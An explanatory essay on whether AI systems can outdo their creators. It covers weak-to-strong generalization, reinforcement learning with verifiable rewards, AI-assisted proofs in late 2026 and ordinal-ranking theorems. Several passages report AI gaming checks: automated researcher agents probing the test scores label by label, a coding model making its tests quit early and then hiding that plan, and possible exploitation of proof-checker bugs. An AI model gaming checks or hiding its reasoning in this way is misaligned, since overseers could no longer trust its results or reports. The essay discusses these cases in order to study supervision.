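Voting only helps a student with several teachers, and the father's child has just one. But suppose the child has spent years watching strong players without anyone explaining what they were doing. The father then goes through a few hundred positions and says which side is better, and he is often wrong. The child may still work out what he is trying to judge and learn to judge it better than he does.

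AI researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization: a student trained on a weaker teacher's labels does better than that teacher. They usually measure it by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is what the same student scores after training on correct labels. With a teacher at 60 percent, a student at 75 percent and a ceiling of 90 percent, the student has closed 15 points of a 30-point gap, so the PGR is 0.5. A perfect copy of the teacher has a PGR of 0, and a student that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. When the gap is small, minor changes in the student's score change the PGR a lot. With a teacher at 80 percent and a ceiling of 82 percent, a one-point change in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

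### The 2023 experiments

The idea comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They had no such systems to experiment on, so they used a small language model in place of the person.

Their models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took roughly ten million times as much computing to pretrain as the smallest. In each experiment they fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels alone.

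The students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts:

- On 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, the PGR was above 0.2 even when the teacher was far smaller than the student. For the largest students it was often above 0.5.
- On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size. With the same teacher, larger students closed less of the gap.
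- In reward modelling, where the model had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, the PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

Burns and colleagues improved on these figures, though no method worked on every task. On the language questions, they changed the training penalty to favour students that were confident in their own answers, even when those answers contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped in chess, but did little for the language questions and nothing for reward modelling.

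### Why the student does not copy every mistake

Training rewarded the students for matching the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited examples and training, we would expect a large enough student to match every label, which would make the PGR zero. So we have to explain why students in practice don't copy the teacher perfectly, and why the labels they fail to match are mostly wrong ones.

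A stronger student can outperform its teacher partly because some of the teacher's mistakes are hard to learn. Suppose a small model judges film reviews by counting cheerful words, and so misreads sarcasm. A large model that has read millions of reviews already has something like the idea "the reviewer liked the film", which fits most of the small model's labels. To fit the rest, the large model would have to learn exactly how the small one counts words, and it would need many more examples to do that.

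The 2023 results are consistent with this. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did, even though the larger students had more capacity to learn those errors. The students still copied some errors, because their rate of agreement with the teacher was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is possible only if they agreed with some wrong answers.

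In 2024 Moses Charikar and colleagues connected the gain to the amount of disagreement. Imagine every rule the student could possibly learn as a point in a region, with the true rule also inside it and the teacher's rule outside. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the teacher. If the region has no dents, the lines from that point to the teacher and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. Pythagoras's theorem then gives, for squared errors:

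student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

Misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

Regions of this kind are rare among real neural networks. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, proved a version that does not need the region to be free of dents or to contain the true rule. It has an extra term, which they call ε:

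student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + ε

The new term is zero if the student matches the average of all the teachers that could have produced it, because averaging removes each teacher's quirks. A student that disagrees with its teacher at random has a large misfit, but ε is also large, so the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement over the teacher.

### Different knowledge

A teacher who is worse overall may still know things the student doesn't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this matters. They used teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 of the earlier language tasks. Before training, the students averaged 75.1 percent. Their teachers, which had already learned the tasks from correct answers, averaged 79.2. After training on the teachers' labels, the students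 reached 82.5, and with correct labels they would have reached 86.3. These averages give a PGR of about 0.46.

The students gained more on tasks where they and their teachers made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the gap between the two models' scores. Similarity therefore seems to matter, but much less than −0.85 would imply.

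Goel and colleagues also looked at test questions that the teacher got wrong but the student trained on correct labels got right. The weakly taught students answered 71.9 percent of these correctly, which they could not have learned from the teacher's answers. On questions that only the teacher got right, they scored 42.2 percent, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge that passed from teacher to student. That probably overstates how much passed, because some of those questions must have been borderline, and a student trained a second time on correct labels might have got them right by luck.

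### Stopping in time

The length of training matters because a network learns some patterns faster than others. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, worked out the consequences for a simple kind of network, in which the first layer is random and fixed and training changes only the output weights. The teacher has a limited number of units and the student has infinitely many. After training for time t, the student has learned this share of any pattern in the teacher's answers:

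share learned = 1 − e^(−ψt)

The number ψ (psi) measures how fast the network learns that pattern. Simple patterns have a high ψ. A small teacher's errors are mostly intricate, so their ψ is low.

Suppose the student learns the true pattern at a speed of 1 and the teacher's errors at a speed of 0.01. At time 5 it has learned 99.3 percent of the true pattern and 4.9 percent of the errors. At time 500 it has learned all of the true pattern and 99.3 percent of the errors. If training never stops, the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher.

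Oliveira and Paquette show that, with the right stopping time, the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. If always guessing zero counts as an error of 1, a teacher with an error of 0.01 could have a student with an error of around 0.0001. They also prove that no stopping time gives a better rate. The result assumes that the network behaves like a simpler random model, which their simulations support. It can also fail when the truth mixes simple and complicated patterns, because the student may need to train for so long to learn the complicated ones that it also learns some errors.

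This student has a much larger network than its teacher, but a student can outperform its teacher without that advantage. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a teacher and a student with the same capacity and learning method, and trained both until they could learn nothing more. The teacher fits a linear formula to noisy data. The student learns from the teacher's answers to new inputs.

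Suppose the formula has 1,000 weights. With 1,000 or more of the teacher's answers, the student can solve for every weight and become an exact copy. With 100, many formulas fit the answers, and the method picks the one with the smallest weights. That formula depends mostly on the quantities that vary most across inputs. If the truth depends mainly on those quantities while the teacher's errors are spread over all the quantities, the student filters out much of the error while keeping much of the truth. With too few answers, it loses the truth as well. Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate exactly how many answers help, which depends on how noisy the teacher's data were and how unevenly the inputs vary.

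### When overtraining destroys the gain

These results imply that a student can learn too much from a weak teacher. In the 2023 reward-modelling experiments, when the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then began to fall before the student had seen every example once. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 in reward modelling and 0.15 on the language questions. But Burns and colleagues could identify that moment only by checking against the correct answers, which a supervisor of a superhuman system would not have.

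More labels can do the same damage as more training. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large 2025 study of distillation by Dan Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the gain in language models, even when the student was much larger. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, and adds that the weak teacher must be reasonably accurate and its confidence must roughly match how often it is right.

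### Nine AI researchers

Weak-to-strong training suits automated research because a computer can score every attempt. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to work on it in 2026. The teacher was a model with half a billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

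One of their methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, estimates how far to trust each of the teacher's labels. Suppose the student initially gives answer A a 70 percent chance of being the better one. The teacher labels B as better, and on questions like this the teacher is right 60 percent of the time. The odds of A against B are then 0.7 × 0.4 to 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.28 to 0.18, so A is still more likely, at about 61 percent. The method trains the student on these corrected labels, uses the improved student to correct them again, and repeats. Another agent used epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure, to find labels that were probably noise, and reached a PGR of 0.62.

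The 0.97 may be somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and so could partly use the final test for practice. Some kept whichever random starting point scored best. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find the correct label. The researchers therefore tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming data that the agents had not used to develop them. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics.

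The researchers then tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They attribute this to the student's first impressions, which were too weak on this data to correct many labels, and suspect that asking the model to reason before choosing would have helped. They did not report a production trial of the method that had reached 0.97. So the agents solved the problem for one pair of small models, and nobody yet knows how much of the solution would work for large ones.

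### Teaching or elicitation?

If the child in our example becomes a good judge of positions after the father's lessons, the father did not necessarily teach that skill. The child may have learned it from years of watching and only needed to find out what the father was asking for. Researchers call this elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the student already has rather than teaching a new one.

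There is good evidence that elicitation explains most of the gain in large language models. Burns and colleagues found that their largest models did about as well on many of the language tasks with five correct examples in a prompt as they did after fine-tuning. Five examples can hardly teach a model to recognise sentiment or follow an argument. Goel and colleagues' student models did well on questions their teachers got wrong, so the students' ability on those questions must have come from somewhere other than the teachers.

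In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how the effect depends on earlier training. They tested hundreds of versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, saved at different points in pretraining. Students from early in pretraining failed to beat their teachers, but later ones succeeded, and the change was fairly abrupt.

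Yao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. In their model, learning a task means finding the right direction in a space with very many dimensions. A random starting direction is almost perpendicular to the right one, and a student that starts there makes no progress even with correct labels. Pretraining can bring the student close enough to learn the rest from weak labels. The proof guarantees this only within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the target, but in simulations it worked from up to about 50 degrees away. However, they deliberately chose a kind of task that nobody can learn from scratch with so few examples, so the need for pretraining is partly built into the model.

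Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe each side's contribution more precisely. Pretraining narrows the student's search to a small region containing the right direction, and the student uses the teacher's labels to find the direction within it. Suppose the whole space has 10,000 dimensions and the region has 100. For one class of tasks, and ignoring constant factors, the student needs about 1,000 of the teacher's labels, whereas the teacher's own training may have needed 10 billion examples. But the teacher's errors limit how accurately the student can find the direction. The proof better explains how a weak teacher can bring out an ability with relatively few labels, without ruining the student's other abilities, than how the student comes to surpass the teacher.

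Elicitation cannot be the whole explanation, because some students surpass their teachers without any earlier training. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's work, the teacher has fitted some of the noise in its data, and the untrained student's limited lessons happen to remove part of that noise. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, prove a similar result for students that start from zero, including students with the same design as their teacher. Like the copy of the father that plays his favourite move every time, these students improve on the teacher by making fewer errors, without learning anything missing from the teacher's answers.

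A student can also go further than that. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied a student that starts from random weights and learns to recognise, say, dogs. Some pictures show an easy clue such as the face, some a hard clue such as the tail, and some show both. The teacher's network is too simple to use tails at all, so on pictures that show only a tail it does no better than guessing. On pictures with both clues, though, it recognises the face and gives the right label. The student sees those labels next to the tails and can learn that tails mean dogs. With enough pictures of this kind, it makes almost no errors, even on pictures where the teacher can only guess. (Oh and colleagues found that training it until it matched every label took it back to roughly the teacher's level.)

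This is teaching, since the student could not recognise dogs beforehand. But the student's knowledge of tails came from the pictures, because the teacher had none to give. The premise that a creation gets what it has only from its creator is therefore false here.

Students have also outperformed their teachers in distillation, but these cases are harder to interpret. In 2018 Tommaso Furlanello and colleagues trained students with the same design as their teachers, starting from random weights, and the students did better. As Burns and colleagues point out, those students also saw the correct labels, so we can't credit the whole gain to the teacher's answers.

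Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *A Stronger Teacher Within*, worked with models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. They made a copy of each model that used many more experts at once, improved the copy by reinforcement learning, and used it to teach the original. The originals outscored their teachers in seven of eight comparisons on mathematics and programming, though once by only 0.1 points. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the student scored 59.3 in mathematics and the teacher 57.2.

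The students outperformed their teachers because of an unusual training target. Ordinary distillation moves the student towards the teacher. Chen and colleagues instead measured how the teacher differed from the original model and moved the student 1.25 times as far in that direction. If the original gives a correct answer odds of 1 to 1 and the teacher gives it 4 to 1, the target is 4 to the power of 1.25, or about 5.7 to 1, which raises the chance of a correct answer from the teacher's 80 percent to about 85. With ordinary distillation, none of the students beat its teacher on average in either subject. A student can therefore outdo its teacher by going further in the direction the teacher moved, but only if that direction was right. It was right here because reinforcement learning had rewarded the teacher for correct answers.

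So earlier training is not strictly necessary, although it probably accounts for most of the effect in today's language models. In practice a student often needs both pretraining and labels. With so few labels, Awano and Suzuki's student could not have found the right direction from either one alone.

### Supervising systems abler than their supervisors

People who supervise an AI system may not need to be able to do its work. If the system already has an ability, their labels may only need to show which ability they want, and labels can do that even when a fair number are wrong. This is the most hopeful reading of the 2023 experiments, but there are several reasons to be cautious.

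The weakest results came from reward modelling, the task closest of the three to what developers do when they train a chatbot on human ratings. Human mistakes may also be easier to copy than a small model's, because a system that has read billions of words by people is very good at predicting what people will say. If raters regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, "what the raters would like" fits their labels better than "what is true", and the system may already have learned both concepts. Burns and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their experiments may give better results than real human supervision would.

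A second worry in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" is that the large models had probably seen people do similar tasks in their pretraining text. An ability that no human has ever shown might be harder to bring out. The paper offers some evidence against this from an experiment with images, in which AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, taught a model that had learned from pictures without labels. The student did considerably better than AlexNet. But people sort pictures easily, so the experiment is only a partial test.

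Supervisors could use other AI systems to label data, but Goel and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If this trend continues, a student will gain less from another model's labels.

Finally, nobody can calculate a PGR without the correct answers. Every experiment described here had them, and the Claude agents could check their score at any time. A supervisor without the correct answers can see that the student disagrees with its labels but cannot directly tell whether the student is right. One option is to train on hard questions and test on questions that people can answer with a lot of time and effort. However, a student that does well on those may still copy its raters' mistakes on questions too hard for anyone to check.

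## Learning from a checker instead of a teacher

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 could try dividing it by each prime number in order, and would succeed on the 23rd attempt, at 83. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

The difference in work between finding factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored a 250-digit number, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core. A laptop can multiply the two factors in a tiny fraction of a second.

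A creator can therefore set problems that it cannot solve. For example, it can give the system a large number to factor, multiply the factors it returns and reward the system if the product equals the original number. The creator needs to know how to multiply, but not how to factor, just as the father who plays chess badly can still recognise checkmate.

Some hard questions have no easy check. Anyone with a table of distances between 40 cities can add up a proposed round trip and see whether it is under 5,000 kilometres. Checking that no other route is shorter is much harder. Nobody knows whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, which is the P versus NP question. But training only requires that checking an answer is easier in practice than finding one.

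### Reinforcing what passes

AI researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes the most common version, which works like this:

1. The model receives a problem and writes a group of attempts, say eight. They differ because a program samples the words at random.
2. A verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
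3. The training program works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the group: advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each failing one gets about −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is about 2.65, so a lone success is reinforced more strongly. Developers repeat this over many thousands of problems.

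If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* treats this as a basic limitation of the method. It also notes that every step in an attempt gets the same credit, so a model can learn bad steps from an attempt that succeeded despite them.

Verifiers differ in how much their creator has to know. In *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an attempt earns a reward if its final answer matches the known one, so somebody must already have solved the problem, although the model may find a method that nobody showed it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists compilers, unit tests (which run part of a program and compare the result with the expected one) and proof checkers. A proof checker accepts any valid proof of a statement and needs no answer key, so developers can use it on statements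 that nobody has proved.

A proof checker also makes the search easier, because it can test each step separately. Ashby calculated that testing components one at a time could reduce an impossible search to about a day's work. Separate testing helps less with proofs than in his example, because a valid step can lead nowhere.

### New ability or more reliable ability?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) questioned whether a model that solves more problems after training has gained ability. They compared trained models with their base models, the versions from before reinforcement learning, and gave both many attempts at each problem.

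Their measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers average this over all the problems in a test. Suppose there are 100 problems. The base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of 80 problems and no chance on the other 20. The trained model has a 90 percent chance on 60 problems and no chance on the other 40. Their scores would be:

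| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 54% |
| 10 | 32% | 60% |
| 28 | 61% | 60% |
| 100 | 80% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems eventually.

Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt and the base models did better with many. The base models could already produce the kinds of reasoning the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what its trained version can do. But they found that distillation could teach a model new patterns of reasoning, which makes sense because a teacher supplies worked solutions, while a checker only passes or fails the student's own.

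One problem with this comparison is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. If the answer to a question is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses have a 63 percent chance of including it. In 2025 Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was also sound, and on some competition problems the trained models then stayed ahead however many attempts both had. But guessing does not explain the results in programming, because a random program almost never passes its tests.

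Another reply is that the training was too short. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed however many attempts it got. It improved most on the tasks the starting model had done worst on. On some mathematics tests, however, the trained model did no better than the starting model, or did worse, when both had many attempts, as Yue and colleagues had also found.

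The loss probably comes from a lack of variety. When several attempts at a problem pass, training reinforces the most common kind of solution most often, and the model gradually stops producing the others, including some it would have needed for other problems. Andre He, Daniel Fried and Sean Welleck found this in theorem proving in 2025. When they gave extra reward to correct proofs to which the model had assigned a low probability, its pass@k improved.

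By 2026 much of the work concerned problems that models fail on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can surpass its base model by training on a curriculum, a set of problems in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. The model starts with problems it sometimes solves, and what it learns from them may help it solve slightly harder ones.

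Part of the dispute is about what counts as having an ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts any base model would eventually write every proof, as would a program that typed at random. The claim that the base model could already do it therefore means little without a limit on the number of attempts. If a proof takes 100 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time, it would succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts, too rarely for anyone to find the proof by sampling. If training raises its success rate to 99 percent per step, it would succeed more than one time in three.

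Yue and colleagues studied much easier cases, where the base model needed hundreds of attempts at most. Training seems to have mostly made those models more reliable. For long chains of reasoning, a large enough gain in reliability is, in practice, a new ability.

### Two results from late 2026

The strongest evidence against a human ceiling comes from mathematics. In both of the following cases, a system that learned from human writing helped to prove something that no human had proved. These cases do not settle the dispute over training, because the companies have not published how often a base model would have found the same proofs.

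The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians define by extending the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex values of s (numbers with a real part and an imaginary part). The function equals zero when s is −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that at every other zero the real part of s is exactly 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes below any limit stays close to the usual estimate. For primes below a million, that estimate is about 130 too high, and the hypothesis implies that the error is less than 550.

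Claude had a lot of help. Levent Alpöge had noticed that two different ideas worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Mowshowitz's timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a result that became a starting point, to November 16.

To certify the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed four things. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the vetted statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

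Mathematicians had been looking for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis for 167 years, but checking the proof took only minutes. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one checker checked all 1.47 million declarations (the definitions and theorems that make up the proof) in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, using 64 processor threads.

The original 17 million lines were also far more than the proof needed. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines five days later. Rubinstein's draft explanation for human readers is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen steps unproved.

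People might soon have proved this without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo has a separate draft proof of about 940 pages, though he says it is far from ready. But he had not published a proof that Claude could have copied.

Subhash Khot proposed the **Unique Games Conjecture** in 2002. Suppose everyone in a large group gets a coloured hat, and each pair of friends has a rule that fixes the colour of one hat once you know the other. If every rule can be obeyed at once, finding the colours is easy. You choose a colour for one person, follow the rules from friend to friend, and start again with another colour if they clash. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell cases where only, say, 99 percent of the rules can be obeyed from cases where no more than 1 percent can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose answers a computer can quickly check.

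Many practical problems are just as hard. One is dividing people between two rooms to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. A fast method known since the 1990s always separates at least 87.8 percent as many pairs as the best division does. If the conjecture is true and P does not equal NP, no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a proof produced by an unreleased model, along with a version that Lean had checked. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years. She told him that the model's proof "feels like something written by someone who’s on psychedelics", but also that it introduces a completely new construction.

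People had come close. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), Dor Minzer of MIT and two students had already proved a result weaker than the AI's, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, but had not finished writing it up. Minzer heard a rumour of the AI proof on September 11, and the three rushed out a 95-page paper three days later.

The other results in the October release vary in certainty. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and repaired fourteen others. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats the company's warning that some results without a Lean version could have problems.

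### Were the theorems already there?

Every theorem these systems proved already followed from known axioms, but so did every theorem that humans have proved. A defender of the old argument who concludes that the systems therefore created nothing must also conclude that Euclid's pupils could not have known more geometry than Euclid did, since everything they deduced followed from axioms he had given them. Explicit knowledge did change in late 2026, because people can now state that the Riemann Hypothesis is true and rely on it.

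The objection does show why mathematics is an especially favourable case. A system can find a proof without making observations, but it needs them to confirm that a new particle exists.

A different objection is that the systems have not really proved anything. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that people can share, follow and learn from. They have a point about what mathematicians value. Terence Tao, quoted in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), had said in March that people prize problems like this one partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection. People cannot get much of that benefit until they understand the proof.

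Claude did better than any mathematician at establishing whether the hypothesis is true, but rather badly at explaining why, which is a separate task with its own measure. According to Landymore, Alpöge expected most of the proof to be unnecessary. Rewarding a system for steps that Lean accepts as valid does not discourage pointless ones, and nobody has a program that can test whether an explanation is clear.

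### Work that nobody can check automatically

Most jobs involve a lot of work like explaining and little like proving. Williams thinks AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Training on verifiable rewards requires a way to score thousands of attempts, and no program can reliably tell a good wedding plan from a bad one.

This is compatible with Yudkowsky's warning that the methods will work for anything we can definitely test. People can agree about which tasks are testable and still disagree about how much power a system would gain from doing only those tasks extremely well.

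The gap between testable and untestable work may narrow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes learned verifiers, such as reward models trained on human ratings, and hybrids that run tests first and then use a model to judge style or safety. Developers can also make part of an open-ended job checkable. For example, a program can check whether the figures in a business plan add up, though no one can prove that the plan is honest. How much this helps depends on how accurate the verifier remains once a system trains against it.

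### When the checker is wrong

A small flaw in a verifier matters most on the hardest problems. Suppose a verifier passes every right answer but also passes one wrong answer in 1,000. If a model gets a problem right half the time, 99.9 percent of the answers that pass are right. But if the problem is so hard that only one attempt in a million is right, about 1,000 wrong answers pass for every right one. Training would then reinforce the kinds of wrong answers that the verifier passes, and the model would produce more of them in the next round.

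In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described something like this in a model that was being trained to program. It learned to make a program quit before all its tests had run, so that no failure appeared. The researchers could see the plan in the model's written reasoning. When they penalised it for writing down such plans, it kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it.

Learned verifiers have the same weakness. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained models to score highly on a reward model, which stood in for human judgement, and kept a separate score that represented the true goal. At first both scores rose. With further training the true score began to fall while the reward model's score kept rising, so anyone who saw only the reward model's score would have missed the decline.

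Even proof checkers have bugs. Lean depends on a small program called the kernel to check every proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people found very few serious bugs in the kernel for many years, until AI models became good at looking for them. In 2026 there was a brief surge of bug discoveries in Lean and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a valid proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to.

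His solution was a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that, if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, it cannot accept a false proof. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Since anyone can run several independent checkers on the same file, a false proof would have to get past all of them.

It may be easier to cheat on the statement than on the proof. Rute (2025) warned in a discussion among Lean users that an AI could make a bad proof look believable by placing inconsistent assumptions before the theorem. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so even a perfect checker would accept the result. People therefore have to read the statement and check that it means what they intended. This was manageable for the Riemann Hypothesis because the statement takes only a few lines of Lean and experts had examined it long before there was a proof.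 A formal description of what hospital software must never do would be far longer, and a system that learned to satisfy it would also learn any mistakes it contained.

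## Proofs that a creator must outrank its creation

Developers who trust a proof checker can accept a theorem they could never have proved themselves. They might also want a proof that the system that found the theorem will only ever produce true statements. Several results in mathematical logic suggest that a creator can have such a proof only if its creation is weaker than it is by at least one measure. These results appear to prove the old argument's conclusion.

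### A scale made of programs

*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) concerns an idealised artificial agent, X, that creates another one, Y. An agent counts as knowing whatever it would list if told to spend eternity listing the facts it knows, and it is truthful if the whole list is true. Alexander proves that if X is truthful, knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful, then X ranks strictly above Y on a certain scale.

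The scale consists of programs that print other programs. Alexander chose these because he wanted a simple stand-in for agents that can build agents that can build agents. A program belongs on the scale if every program it prints belongs there too. Its rank is the smallest number higher than the ranks of all the programs it prints:

- The program "End" stops at once and prints nothing, so it has rank 0.
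- A program that prints "End" has rank 1, and a program that prints that program has rank 2.
- A program that runs for ever and prints all of these in turn needs a rank higher than every finite number. Mathematicians call this rank ω (omega).
- A program that prints the program of rank ω has rank ω + 1.

Numbers that continue the count in this way are called ordinals. After ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on comes ω·2, and much later ω². Alexander argues that each big jump takes a new idea, because anyone who understands the previous idea can already apply it as many times as they like.

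An agent's own rank is the smallest ordinal higher than the rank of every program that it knows to belong on the scale. The proof then goes like this:

1. Suppose someone tells Y to list, for ever, the programs that it knows to belong on the scale.
2. X knows Y's code, so X can write a program, P, that prints exactly this list. X does not have to run P.
3. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything P prints belongs on the scale. X therefore knows that P belongs there too.
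4. P's rank is the smallest ordinal higher than the rank of everything on Y's list. That is also the definition of Y's rank, so the two are equal.
5. X's rank is higher than the rank of any program that X knows to belong on the scale, including P. So X ranks above Y.

For example, if Y knew only about the programs of ranks 0 and 1, Y's rank would be 2. P would print those two programs and also have rank 2, and X's rank would be at least 3.

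Every descending sequence of ordinals ends. A sequence that starts at ω must go next to a finite number, however large, and then has at most that many steps left. So there cannot be an endless line of truthful agents in which each one creates the next, knows its code and knows that it is truthful. Alexander compares this to the Knight-Darwin law, the biological principle that no line of organisms fertilises itself for ever without an occasional cross with another individual.

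### What the theorem assumes

Alexander had published the rigorous version in 2019 in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, where he offered it as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He also cited a 1951 remark by the logician Kurt Gödel that a creator must know everything about what he creates, since it can have no property that he did not give it. This claim is close to the transfer premise and fails for explicit knowledge in the same way. Someone who writes a program to print the 10,000th prime gives the program all its properties, usually without knowing the number.

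The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that knowledge is closed under deduction, meaning that X knows whatever follows from what it knows. The theorem is therefore about implied knowledge, and it can rank a creator above a creation that is far better at finding things out.

Suppose developers build a system that asserts only what Lean has accepted, and that they know its code and know that Lean accepts only truths. By the theorem, the developers, treated as perfect reasoners, then outrank the system. They accept everything it will ever assert, and they also know that everything Lean accepts is true, which Lean cannot prove if it is consistent. But in this sense of "know", anyone who accepts Lean's axioms knows the Riemann Hypothesis if it follows from them, even if they have never seen a proof. Even when its conditions hold, the theorem does not rule out a system finding proofs that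 its developers could not find.

Alexander says much the same about his own result. He allows that Y may be so much faster than X that X could never simulate it, and that Y may be better at solving practical problems. He also says that his scale measures only one kind of mathematical knowledge, so an agent could do well at other problems and badly at ordinals. But logicians measure the strength of formal theories in a similar way, so the scale is not arbitrary.

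Another assumption is that Y gets no outside help. In the 2019 paper, the agents are in effect shut in empty rooms with their senses cut off. An agent outside such a room might raise its rank by believing a mathematics professor who tells it that some very large ordinal has a place on the scale. Alexander replies that a machine can have made only finitely many observations by any given time, so we could tell X about all of Y's observations and then compare the two agents. The theorem then holds because the creator has been given everything the creation has learned. A father would likewise have as much implied knowledge as his daughter if she came home from the chess club each evening and repeated every word she had heard.

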